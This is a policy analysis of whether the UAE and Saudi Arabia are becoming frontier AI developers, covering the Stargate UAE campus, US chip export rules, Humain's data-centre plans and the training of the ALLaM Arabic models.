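### Trying the test on awkward cases

A state that leases land to a foreign lab has not joined the AI race, even if the lab installs 500,000 H100s there and trains the best model in the world, because the lab decides what to train. If the rent included 50,000 of those chips for the state's own use, the state would become a buyer as well as a landlord. With a capable institute to use them, it might become a trainer too, but that many chips would still be far too few for a frontier run.

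A state whose wealth fund owns 20% of a leading lab, without a seat on the board, is harder to rule out as an entrant, but the stake alone does not make it one. The lab has the compute and the ambition, and it reacts to its rivals within weeks, but it would do so even if the fund sold its shares. If the fund held a majority and could appoint the chief executive, the state would direct a frontier developer and would count as an entrant, even with every chip abroad. Its position would be vulnerable, since the lab's home government could restrict what the owner received. Britain is in roughly the opposite position, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google bought the company in 2014 and the British government does not direct it.

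A state has not joined the AI race if a public institute trains a modest model in the national language, much as Sweden did with GPT-SW3. The state directs the work and may control the result more fully than any other government in these examples, down to the choice of training text. But the institute has neither the compute for a frontier training run nor the aim of matching the leaders. A new model from OpenAI would not change its timetable, which probably depends on grants and on how fast it can collect text.

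The most misleading case is an institute that tops a public benchmark by downloading the best open-weight model and training it further on mathematics problems. Its high score is no evidence of frontier-scale computing, because further training can be cheap (R1's cost about a twentieth as much as V3's training). Its progress would also depend on which model someone else released next. Observers could still be misled, because the institute's aim may be evident and the press would certainly describe it as having caught up.

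The institute would meet all four conditions if it had 175,000 chips, used them to further train a foreign model and sped up whenever the leaders did, because none of the conditions requires training from scratch. That seems right, since the state would be competing with the leaders even though it depended on a supplier for its starting model, much as nearly everyone depends on Nvidia for chips.

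### How Chatham House sorts the options

The London think tank Chatham House offers a different classification in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026), which lists four options for countries other than the United States and China. They can specialise, making themselves indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has done with ASML's chip-printing machines and Taiwan with TSMC's factories. They can align with one superpower in return for access to its technology, as the UAE has with the United States. They can share costs and bargaining power with one another, as EU members do. Or they can hedge, as Chatham House says Japan and Singapore do, by combining several foreign suppliers with domestic strengths in areas where independence is essential.

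Each option has a drawback. A state that specializes has to guess which component will matter in the 2030s, and one that aligns with a partner is exposed if the partner's priorities change. Sharing requires trust and discipline among governments. Hedging requires scarce expertise to make American, European and Chinese technology work together, and it may make all the suppliers suspicious. Open-weight models make hedging easier, because a government can adapt several of them and avoid dependence on one company.

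These options describe a country's relations with its suppliers, while the five roles describe what it does with chips and models. The options and roles do not correspond one-to-one. An aligned state might be a host, a shareholder, an adopter or all three, and the UAE also trains its own models. The Netherlands can hold a strong position through ASML without taking any of the five roles. The Chatham House scheme is probably more useful for a government that wants to know what terms to negotiate. It recommends, for example, that an aligned state get written conditions for when its partner may suspend access.

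The scheme is less useful for finding out whether new states have entered the race. It defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China, so no middle power could count as an entrant, whatever it built. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) instead defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that "currently hosts no frontier developer", which means a country can stop being one. This definition is hard to apply to Britain, because DeepMind is based there and Britain could regulate it.

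Chatham House bases its pessimism partly on a review of national strategies, from which it concludes that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. This bears on the aim condition, although a state could want to match the leaders without hoping to dominate them. Chatham House also cites private investment in AI in 2024, which was $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. But the figure for China was $9.3 billion, only about twice Britain's, and Chinese companies are within months of the frontier. These figures also leave out state money, of which China spends a good deal, so they are weak evidence that a state with a large fund could not follow.

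### Hosts that might become trainers

A critic could say the test is applied too early. A state that hosts a foreign lab today gains power lines, buildings, engineers who can run large clusters, and a lab that would find it expensive to leave. When the leases expire, or earlier if the state bargains well, it could train its own models. Chatham House thinks energy may be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030 and may give middle powers more leverage than any other input.

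The arithmetic supports the critic. At Heim's rate of 500 B200s per megawatt, a fifth of a one-gigawatt campus would hold about 100,000 of them, each doing at least twice the work of an H100. That would satisfy the current computing condition. xAI's rapid rise also suggests that a host with chips, money and a good team might join the race quickly.

The obstacles to a host state joining the race are mostly legal and human. A foreign owner or operator controls the chips for the length of the contract, and the American export licence may limit who can use them and for what. The chips may be several generations old when the lease ends, and hosting them doesn't give the state its tenant's research experience. These obstacles are serious, but a state can remove some of them at the start by negotiating for its own share of the capacity.

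It is better to classify a host state by what it does at a given date than by what it might do, since the second test would make almost any country with cheap power an entrant. One sign that a host is becoming an entrant would be a team with a record of training large models. The strongest sign would be a contract and an export licence that let the state's own institute train on a large share of the newest chips.

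## Hosting another country's AI company: the UAE's Stargate campus

The biggest hosting project outside the United States is in Abu Dhabi, where G42, a state-backed Emirati technology company, is building data centres for OpenAI. The UAE has plentiful energy, large state investment funds and two families of its own models, Falcon and K2. It is probably the host country most likely to start training frontier models soon.

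### The campus and the cluster

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres, originally on a single site of about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE, which press reports often confuse with the whole campus, is its first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster. The partners announced it a week after President Trump helped unveil the campus in May 2025. Andrea Zanon, an adviser on investment and geopolitical risk, wrote in The National in October 2026 that everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

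The US Department of Commerce announced that G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. It described the computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest clouds, such as Amazon and Microsoft. From Abu Dhabi, cloud companies could respond quickly to users within 3,200 kilometres, an area that holds nearly half the world's population. This proximity mainly helps inference, because distance delays answers to users but hardly affects training.

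G42 is building the Stargate UAE cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco and Japan's SoftBank are also partners. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user of the chips and G42 as their likely owner. If that is right, G42 buys the hardware, bears the risk that it loses value, and rents it to OpenAI, which appears to be the anchor customer (the buyer whose advance commitment makes it possible to finance a data centre).

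Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The site is in the UAE and the chips probably belong to an Emirati company close to the state, while the operators are American and the models are OpenAI's.

### The first 200 megawatts

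The first phase of Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts. The partners said in May 2025 that they would fill it with Nvidia's GB300 systems, then the most advanced on sale, but didn't say how many. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a 72-chip GB300 server draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts would run about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. Epoch AI puts the same phase at 253,000 H100-equivalents and $7.6 billion. Together, the two estimates imply that each GB300 chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

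Epoch AI projects that the full one-gigawatt cluster will have the computing capacity of about 2 million H100s and cost $37.9 billion, with a median completion date of January 2028. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion. Between the first phase and the finished cluster, power would grow fivefold and computing capacity eightfold, presumably because Epoch AI expects newer chips in the later buildings. Nvidia would have to deliver most of those chips in 2027, but G42's current permission to import them expires that April.

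The electricity is easier to find. Zanon cites figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie showing that the UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025 and its data centres about 3. Running 200 megawatts at full load all year would add 1.75 terawatt-hours, or 1% of national consumption. If the 200 megawatts refers to IT power, cooling and other losses could raise the share to about 1.4%. The whole gigawatt would equal around 5% of national consumption, nearly three times what all the country's data centres use now, and the 5-gigawatt campus about a quarter.

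No country has enough idle generating capacity to supply the campus, so the UAE is building more. State-backed companies have arranged financing for a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that will deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and for a 1-gigawatt gas plant meant specifically for data centres. Zanon argues that the UAE's real advantage is coordination, because state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together. By contrast, an American developer can wait years for a grid connection.

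The campus's first 200 megawatts were probably not yet running in early December 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that they would start before the end of the year. EconoTimes reported in late October that G42 still expected a 2026 opening but had not named a date. An executive at a state AI company told the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano that work had never stopped, and the paper described this first phase as almost finished.

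Epoch AI's page, updated on 18 November, lists the current capacity as zero. That figure may be out of date, because the latest detailed satellite image on the page is from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete and there was no clear sign of others. Epoch AI had projected that both would be operating by 1 December 2026, based partly on a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, that had been delayed by more than a year. It is safest to describe the site as nearly finished but not confirmed to be operating.

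### The bargain with Washington

The chips can reach Abu Dhabi only with American permission. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* puts the Emirati pledge at $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States over a decade, with the two sides matching each other dollar for dollar. The UAE has renewed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure, according to *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls.

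Some of that money is already being spent. G42's cloud company, Core42, is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Together the two sites would have two-fifths the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. The break with China concerns only AI, and two Emirati state funds, Adia and Mubadala, still invest there.

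The number of chips on offer has changed several times. American officials at one point planned to approve about 100,000 a year for the whole country, and later up to 500,000, as The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports. Some of them thought that the United States got too little for the increase and that the May 2025 accord lacked detailed security conditions. The larger quota was to last at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030, two sources told Reuters in a report that Malay Mail (2025) carried. The approvals then came in stages:

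| Date | What Washington offered or allowed | G42's part |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Draft agreement on 500,000 advanced chips a year | 100,000 a year |
| October 2025 | First licences, for American companies' data centres in the UAE | None |
| November 2025 | Licences for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents |
| July 2026 | Licence-free imports for named organisations | No stated limit, until 6 April 2027 |

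In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia chips each to G42 and Humain (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute was still urging the department to publish them (*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the conditions limit what G42 may train, or only who may enter the building and who may rent time on the chips.

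The July rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), went much further. It moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes America's closest export-control partners. It kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips but exempted UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or bodies that work on government contracts or grants, so these would need their own approval.

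The American companies' exemption has no end date, but G42's and Core42's expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If G42 and Core42 have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep the exemption. The Commerce Secretary would decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

Nobody outside the US government seems to know what G42 would have to do to become a US company. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM for *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause. G42 might have to register in an American state, sell a majority stake to an American buyer, or put the most sensitive parts of its business under a separate board that Americans control. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 pointed to its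 American shareholders and partnerships and declined to discuss specifics. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring the company.

The deadline leaves G42, the landlord, with weaker rights to import chips than its tenants, Oracle and OpenAI. If its exemption lapsed, they could keep bringing new chips into the UAE, while G42 would need a licence for each shipment. G42's installed chips would presumably stay, because the rule covers exports and transfers, but a cluster that gets no new chips quickly becomes outdated.

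The November 2026 rule that restricts overseas data centres serving Chinese companies also affects the UAE. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to the UAE, again with an exception for approved organisations. Its limit on computing for Chinese companies treats linked data centres as one, so G42 could not get round it by dividing a large Chinese customer's work among connected sites. An exporter must also be able to show what checks the data centre makes on its customers, which provides a way to enforce the promise to cut AI ties with China.

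Saudi Arabia has less secure access than the UAE because it holds a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE has a standing status in the regulations. Park attributes the difference partly to defence ties, since the United States has designated only the UAE and India as Major Defense Partners. She also thinks Washington may find the UAE's compliance easier to monitor because BIS keeps an export control officer there. The UAE's agreement came six months before Saudi Arabia's, but Park gives this little weight.

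### How much stays with Emirati users

The clearest figure for the Emirati share comes from the May 2025 draft agreement, under which G42 would receive 20% of the chips and American companies the rest. In *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, SemiAnalysis expected G42 to keep its share for its own cloud and data centres. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, according to The Star.

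Even a fifth may overstate what Emirati developers can use, because a company that owns chips can rent them to anyone. G42's yearly quota of 100,000 chips equals the estimated number in the first phase of Stargate UAE. If G42 fills that phase from its quota, OpenAI gets the use of a whole year's allowance. This is an inference from two estimates, and the July rule may have let G42 buy many more chips since. The Abu Dhabi government's AI cloud has just over 4,000 chips.

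Most Emirati organisations will use the campus as OpenAI's customers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the cluster will let every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE connect to the world's most advanced models. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that ADNOC will use OpenAI's software to plan production, analyse oil fields and compare the value of different sales. The federal government plans to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, in half of its sectors within two years.

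Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, wants the UAE to go "from an energy exporter to become an intelligence exporter", and The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026) reports his estimate that services from the campus could reach four billion people. EconoTimes points out that this figure counts potential users and that G42's announcement names no overseas customers. If OpenAI operates the cluster and runs its own models there, most of the exported intelligence will come from American models, and the UAE will earn rent for hosting them.

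At the same event, the UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, warned that businesses relying on public models and cloud services risked extinction. He was referring to companies whose competitors can copy everything they have, but the warning is hard to square with a national project that offers every company in the country the same American models.

### Stakes in American labs

The UAE also owns stakes in the companies it would have to compete with. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The size of these stakes is mostly unknown. According to EnterpriseAM, Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing shows that no Gulf investor owns 5% or more, the level at which the company would have had to name them.

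Existing investors expect Anthropic to be valued at $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, which would make a stake just below 5% worth $75 billion or more. There is no evidence that MGX's stake is anywhere near that large, and even a stake of that size would not let Abu Dhabi decide what Anthropic trains. Owning shares in three leading labs may weaken the case for a national frontier programme, because the state profits when those labs stay ahead.

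MGX may also come to own chips. In its July rule, BIS said it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX to send chips and servers to the UAE. This drew criticism because of the fund's dealings with World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a fixed value. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule.

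Another Abu Dhabi investment vehicle bought 49% of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. Before the November elections, Democratic lawmakers said that if they won Congress, they would investigate whether the deal influenced the chip approvals. They have since won both houses. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute doubts that the policy will reverse, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other. He is probably right about the campus as a whole, but an administration under pressure could still hurt G42 simply by letting its exemption lapse in April.

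### Iranian strikes and the redesign

The war that began in February 2026 has raised a different doubt about the campus. After American and Israeli air strikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had struck Amazon in Bahrain because the site helped provide intelligence to the US military.

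Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, when the company said it could not recover data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones (groups of data centres that operate separately). Other governments may find this the most worrying detail, because a ministry that keeps its data at home for control can lose all of it in one attack unless it also keeps a copy somewhere else.

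In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had targeted during the war. In October, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guard warned that AI facilities across the region could be hit if fighting resumed.

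On 11 September Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the UAE was quietly revising the plan. Four of them said the 5-gigawatt project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. They were also adding drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment to the design. The first phase of the original campus was to continue with some extra protection against air attack.

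G42 neither confirmed nor denied the report. It replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned, and that its details were under "continuous review in line with the security, resilience and operational standards" suited to such infrastructure. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect cost and timing.

Zanon notes that dispersal adds costs because each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. It also makes the campus less suitable for training, perhaps only moderately if each site has a few hundred megawatts and fast links, but severely if the sites are small bunkers. If the redesign goes ahead, it would therefore favour using the campus mainly to serve users.

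A state also has fewer places to move its work than a global cloud company does. Jesse Marks, who runs the advisory firm Rihla, told EnterpriseAM that when Amazon loses a building, it can shift the services to a data centre in another country. A government running its own servers would need to arrange hosting abroad. One model is Estonia's "digital embassy", which since 2019 has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that local officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. No Gulf state has one yet. Marks thinks the difficulty is persuading a host to accept data that it cannot see.

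The attacks have not stopped construction in the region. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity, with another 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. Security consultants say advanced protection can account for up to 5% of construction costs. A state can afford that, though interceptors and buildings inside mountains would presumably cost more.

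### Whose training capacity grows

The campus primarily expands OpenAI's capacity. The first phase, equivalent to 253,000 H100 chips, would add about 15% to the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and the full gigawatt would more than double it. Even if OpenAI uses the campus only to answer requests, it can free chips elsewhere for training. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States must add computing capacity through partners abroad to stay ahead of China, and it does not treat the Gulf as a third competitor.

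The campus does not make the UAE a state entrant in the race under the four-part test. The UAE meets the first condition without Stargate because the state directs institutions that train models, including the makers of Falcon and K2.

On paper, the Emirati fifth of the chips could support serious frontier work, so the UAE is closer to having enough computing power than the hosting arrangement suggests. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and Epoch AI's conversion, G42's 35,000 licensed chips could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 200 days, and a full year's quota of 100,000 could do it in about 70. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that G42 could buy between 1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents over the life of the deal. Anthropic used about 1.2 million at the end of 2025.

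To train a frontier model with its chip quota, G42 would have to keep the chips for itself, put enough of them in one place or on a few well-connected sites, and have permission to train on them throughout the run. There is no public sign that it has done this. Leading developers' training runs also keep growing, so a quota that looked ample when the two governments drafted it will cover much less of a frontier run by 2028.

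The UAE also lacks the aim of competing to train larger models. Xiao talks about selling AI services, and Al Olama about giving a population of 10 million the output of 50 or 100 million. Both goals can be met with someone else's models. Al Olama also said that the leadership now reviews its AI plans every six months instead of annually. The changes he described follow what AI can do, from computer vision to language models and then agents, and he did not mention any plan to train a larger model in response to a competitor.

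The UAE's most drastic option would be to take over the site. It controls the land and the electricity, and OpenAI could not move 100,000 chips out of the country without its consent. The UAE could then run the best open-weight models for its whole population or train its own model. But it would lose access to new chips, the American operators and probably much of the software, and it would risk its military partnership with the United States while Iran was threatening the same buildings. The power to interrupt OpenAI's service is useful in negotiations over rent or the Emirati share, but much less useful for developing frontier models, because the UAE would need American chips again for the next model.

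Soliman sees a slower path, in which Gulf states gain autonomy by becoming part of America's computing network, helped by open-source models, energy and capital. That could happen if G42's own share of the chips grew and G42 were free to use it. The clause about becoming a US company could have the opposite effect. If G42 sold a majority stake to an American buyer to keep its supply after April 2027, the UAE would keep the buildings and the rent but lose control of the Emirati company best placed to buy a frontier cluster.

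## A state-owned AI company: Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain belongs entirely to two Saudi state-controlled bodies, so its ownership is simpler than G42's. It develops data centres for foreign companies, sells computing time at home, holds shares in an American lab, offers its own Arabic model, ALLaM, and has commissioned another from a Chinese developer. Depending on the activity, Saudi Arabia could appear to be a landlord, an investor or a competitor to OpenAI.

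### Ownership

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025 to work on data centres, cloud platforms, AI models and applications. In October 2025, PIF and Aramco, the state oil company, signed a non-binding outline of a share sale. They closed the deal on 1 November 2026 (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026). Aramco now holds 49% and PIF 51%. Aramco is paying $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and will also contribute AI, computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026).

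EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) lists what Aramco gains: a share in the demand for AI computing, a buyer for its own digital assets, and infrastructure for its oil, gas and chemicals operations. Aramco needs no frontier model for any of this. But the ownership determines who directs Humain, so any model the company trains itself would meet the first condition of the four-part test.

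### Announced, financed and running capacity

Humain wants 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. If the 3 gigawatts refers to IT power, it would support about 1.5 million B200 chips, which is more computing power than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Signed loans and building contracts cover much less capacity, and even less is available to customers today.

The first state loans came in November 2026, when the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million). Arab News reports that up to 1.1 billion riyals will pay for chips with an IT load of about 25 megawatts. The other 1.4 billion is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve data centres of up to 1 gigawatt. The loan for chips probably covers less than half of their cost, because the servers and networks for 25 megawatts would cost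 about $650 million at Epoch AI's rates. A non-binding framework announced in January had described up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts.

In October, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. The first 14 megawatts, due from the last quarter of 2026, would use about 6,000 chips in Nvidia's B300 systems. The other 70 megawatts would use about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips from mid-2027. The Rubin part, which is most of the plan, depends on final agreements, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» و«إنفيديا» توسعان تعاونهما في السعودية بقدرة 84 ميغاواط*. When Humain launched, the two companies set a much larger goal of up to 500 megawatts within five years.

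Work has also begun on a 250-megawatt data centre under a contract with Al Moammar Information Systems worth 8.8 billion riyals ($2.3 billion), EnterpriseAM reports. The contract comes to about $9 million per megawatt, compared with the roughly $12 million implied by Epoch AI's figures for everything except servers and networks, so it probably covers the building and its power supply but no chips.

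| Project or loan | Power | Share of the 2030 target | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 chips for Humain's cloud | 14 MW | 0.5% | Deployment due to start this quarter |
| State loan for chips | 25 MW | 0.8% | Signed |
| Rubin chips | 70 MW | 2.3% | Awaiting final agreements |
| First buildings of a campus at Neom | 100 MW | 3.3% | Under construction |
| Al Moammar data centre | 250 MW | 8.3% | Contract in execution |
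| State loan for grid connections | Up to 1,000 MW | 33% | Signed, but pays for no buildings or chips |

The rows overlap because the loan may pay for chips in the Nvidia plan, and those chips will need some of the buildings. The whole Nvidia plan is 2.8% of the 2030 target.

Some of Humain's computing already serves customers. In September, TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reported that the company had opened a cloud on Nvidia B300 systems and was running a second system on AMD's MI355X chips. The report does not give the power capacity of either. The size of the next orders suggests that the total is in the tens of megawatts at most, or 1% to 3% of the capacity Humain wants by 2030.

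Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, told EnterpriseAM in October that the company was aiming for 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. That is hard to believe if he meant finished data centres, since even the first 100 megawatts at Neom, the new city Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea, will open in stages from the last quarter of that year. The figure may include capacity that Humain expects to have under contract or construction.

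### Why Humain signs customers first

Humain cannot pay for its plans with its shareholders' money alone. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 3 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion. Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash would pay for roughly 70 megawatts.

Amin's answer is to find anchor customers first. Humain can then borrow against the predictable income from their contracts, bring in outside investors and build. It is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a domestic infrastructure fund, with a separate fund for chips and other computing equipment. Separate funds make sense because chips lose their value within a few years, while a building and its grid connection last for decades.

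Humain's first anchor customer for the Neom campus is Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts, half of the capacity under construction. Nebius would install Nvidia hardware there and serve its own customers around the world. DataVolt, Humain's partner in the project, will own and operate the site, according to EnterpriseAM. Humain would therefore not control the buildings, and probably not Nebius's chips either.

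Other foreign companies have larger plans or clearer intentions to train:

- **xAI** plans a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom with Humain.
- **Together AI**, an American cloud company, plans a 250-megawatt data centre with Humain for both inference and training.
- **Cohere**, the Canadian AI lab, would get at least 50 megawatts for its next generation of models, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*.
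- **An unnamed American customer** would get 50 of the 70 megawatts of Rubin chips, from June 2027.

Including Nebius, these plans total about 900 megawatts, or 850 if the unnamed company is xAI or Together AI. That is nearly a third of the 2030 target. Humain's own cloud would receive 34 megawatts under the Nvidia plan.

Together AI forecasts more than $5 billion in annualised revenue within the first year of its partnership. At 500 B200s per megawatt, 250 megawatts would hold 125,000 chips, and each would have to earn about $4.60 an hour, day and night, to reach that figure. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, which has less than half the power, so the forecast is possible only if almost every chip has a paying user.

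This way of raising money limits who can train models in Saudi Arabia. Lenders rely on the tenant's contract, so Humain could not give a tenant's chips to its own researchers without losing the income that pays the debt. Cohere, xAI, or the customers of Nebius and Together AI would do most of the training in these buildings. The hosting business therefore fails the first two conditions of the test, because the Saudi state neither directs those companies nor can use their chips. Even the higher 2027 target is weak evidence of a race, since a landlord would also build faster if more tenants were interested.

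A state could be the anchor customer of its own AI company. If Aramco or a ministry committed to renting several hundred megawatts for ten years, lenders would treat it like any other reliable tenant, and the state could use the chips to train whatever it wanted. Humain has instead described a plan in which paying customers reduce the burden on its owners, but the government could easily change this if it decided that a national frontier model was worth the cost.

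### The cloud for Saudi users

Humain's cloud business rents out computing power and sells access to models. Its customers include government bodies and companies in the kingdom, and Adobe is moving some of its work from the region onto Qualcomm chips there. In December 2025 the Interior Ministry gave its staff access to Humain Chat, an ALLaM-based assistant that the company had adapted for government use, as Zawya's *Ministry of Interior and HUMAIN launch strategic partnership at Absher Conference* reports.

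The same chips could also train models, and Amin presents training as a service to customers. If each B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, the 6,000 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about eight days. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them more than three years.

Humain also plans to add 20 megawatts of Rubin chips to the cloud, about 6,000 more. Generously assuming that each does four times the work of a B300, the cloud would have about 75,000 H100-equivalents by late 2027. It could then match the computing used to train Grok 4, a model from July 2025, in about eight months, but only if Humain turned away every other customer for that time. The cloud would still fall short of the second condition, though no longer by a factor of a hundred.

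Humain is putting its own products on an American cloud. On 26 August 2026, it announced that it intended to offer ALLaM through Microsoft's developer platform and Copilot assistant, with engineers from both companies helping customers (HUMAIN, 2026). Five days later, the two companies said they would sell Humain One, software that lets employees work with company systems through AI agents, together with Copilot. HUMAIN (2026) sets a target of one million users across the Middle East and Africa and says that Microsoft's Azure cloud will host the service. American law would then reach Saudi companies' data through Microsoft, wherever the servers were. The agreements help Humain find users but do not bring Saudi Arabia closer to training a frontier model.

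### ALLaM

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, developed the ALLaM language models before Humain was founded. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes four models. Three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, started from the weights of Meta's Llama 2. The fourth, with 7 billion, started from random values.

Llama 2 was weak in Arabic and often split Arabic words into single letters, so it used many more tokens for the same text. The team trained a separate tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) on Arabic and added its tokens to Llama's vocabulary. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. For each new token, the team started with the average of the lists for the pieces Llama would have split it into, and the model learned much faster than it did from random numbers.

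The team then continued training on a mixture of 55% English and 45% Arabic text, which it chose after trying six proportions. The English text preserved the abilities the model had gained in earlier training. Arabic text was scarce, so the agency supplemented the 270 billion tokens it collected with another 270 billion machine-translated from English. The models with 7 and 13 billion weights trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of this mixture, and the largest on 600 billion. The model built from scratch was first trained on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on the same mixture. It did better than the Llama-based model of the same size.

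The work was serious but modest in scale. The team had between 128 and 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips and used about 5 million GPU-hours. That is more than DeepSeek used for V3's final run, though an A100 does about a third as much work per hour as the H800s DeepSeek used. Assuming six operations per active weight per token, training the from-scratch model took about 2.2 × 10²³ operations. V3 took 15 times as many, and Grok 4 took more than 2,000 times as many.

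According to *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025), Humain Chat runs on a later model, ALLaM 34B, the most capable version open to the public. The 2024 paper does not include this model among its four, so it leaves open whether ALLaM 34B began from random weights. The answer matters little for the frontier, because training 34 billion weights from scratch on the same 5.2 trillion tokens would have taken about a third of V3's computing.

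Evidence of ALLaM's quality is limited. Nacar gave the model 23 prompts five times each, covering standard Arabic, five dialects, mixed languages, reasoning and safety. Three AI models graded the 115 answers, and Nacar concluded that ALLaM was ready for practical use. Nacar tested only ALLaM, so the scores don't show how it compares with other models. The 2024 versions led several Arabic benchmarks when they were released.

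The UAE has since released much larger Arabic models. Jais 3 came out in October 2026 in six sizes, from 900 million to 375 billion weights, all based on K2 Horizon, another family of open models from Abu Dhabi. Gulf News' *UAE launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents* reports that the largest matches the strongest open models at understanding Arabic on a set of 24 benchmarks that its developers assembled.

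### Models from other companies

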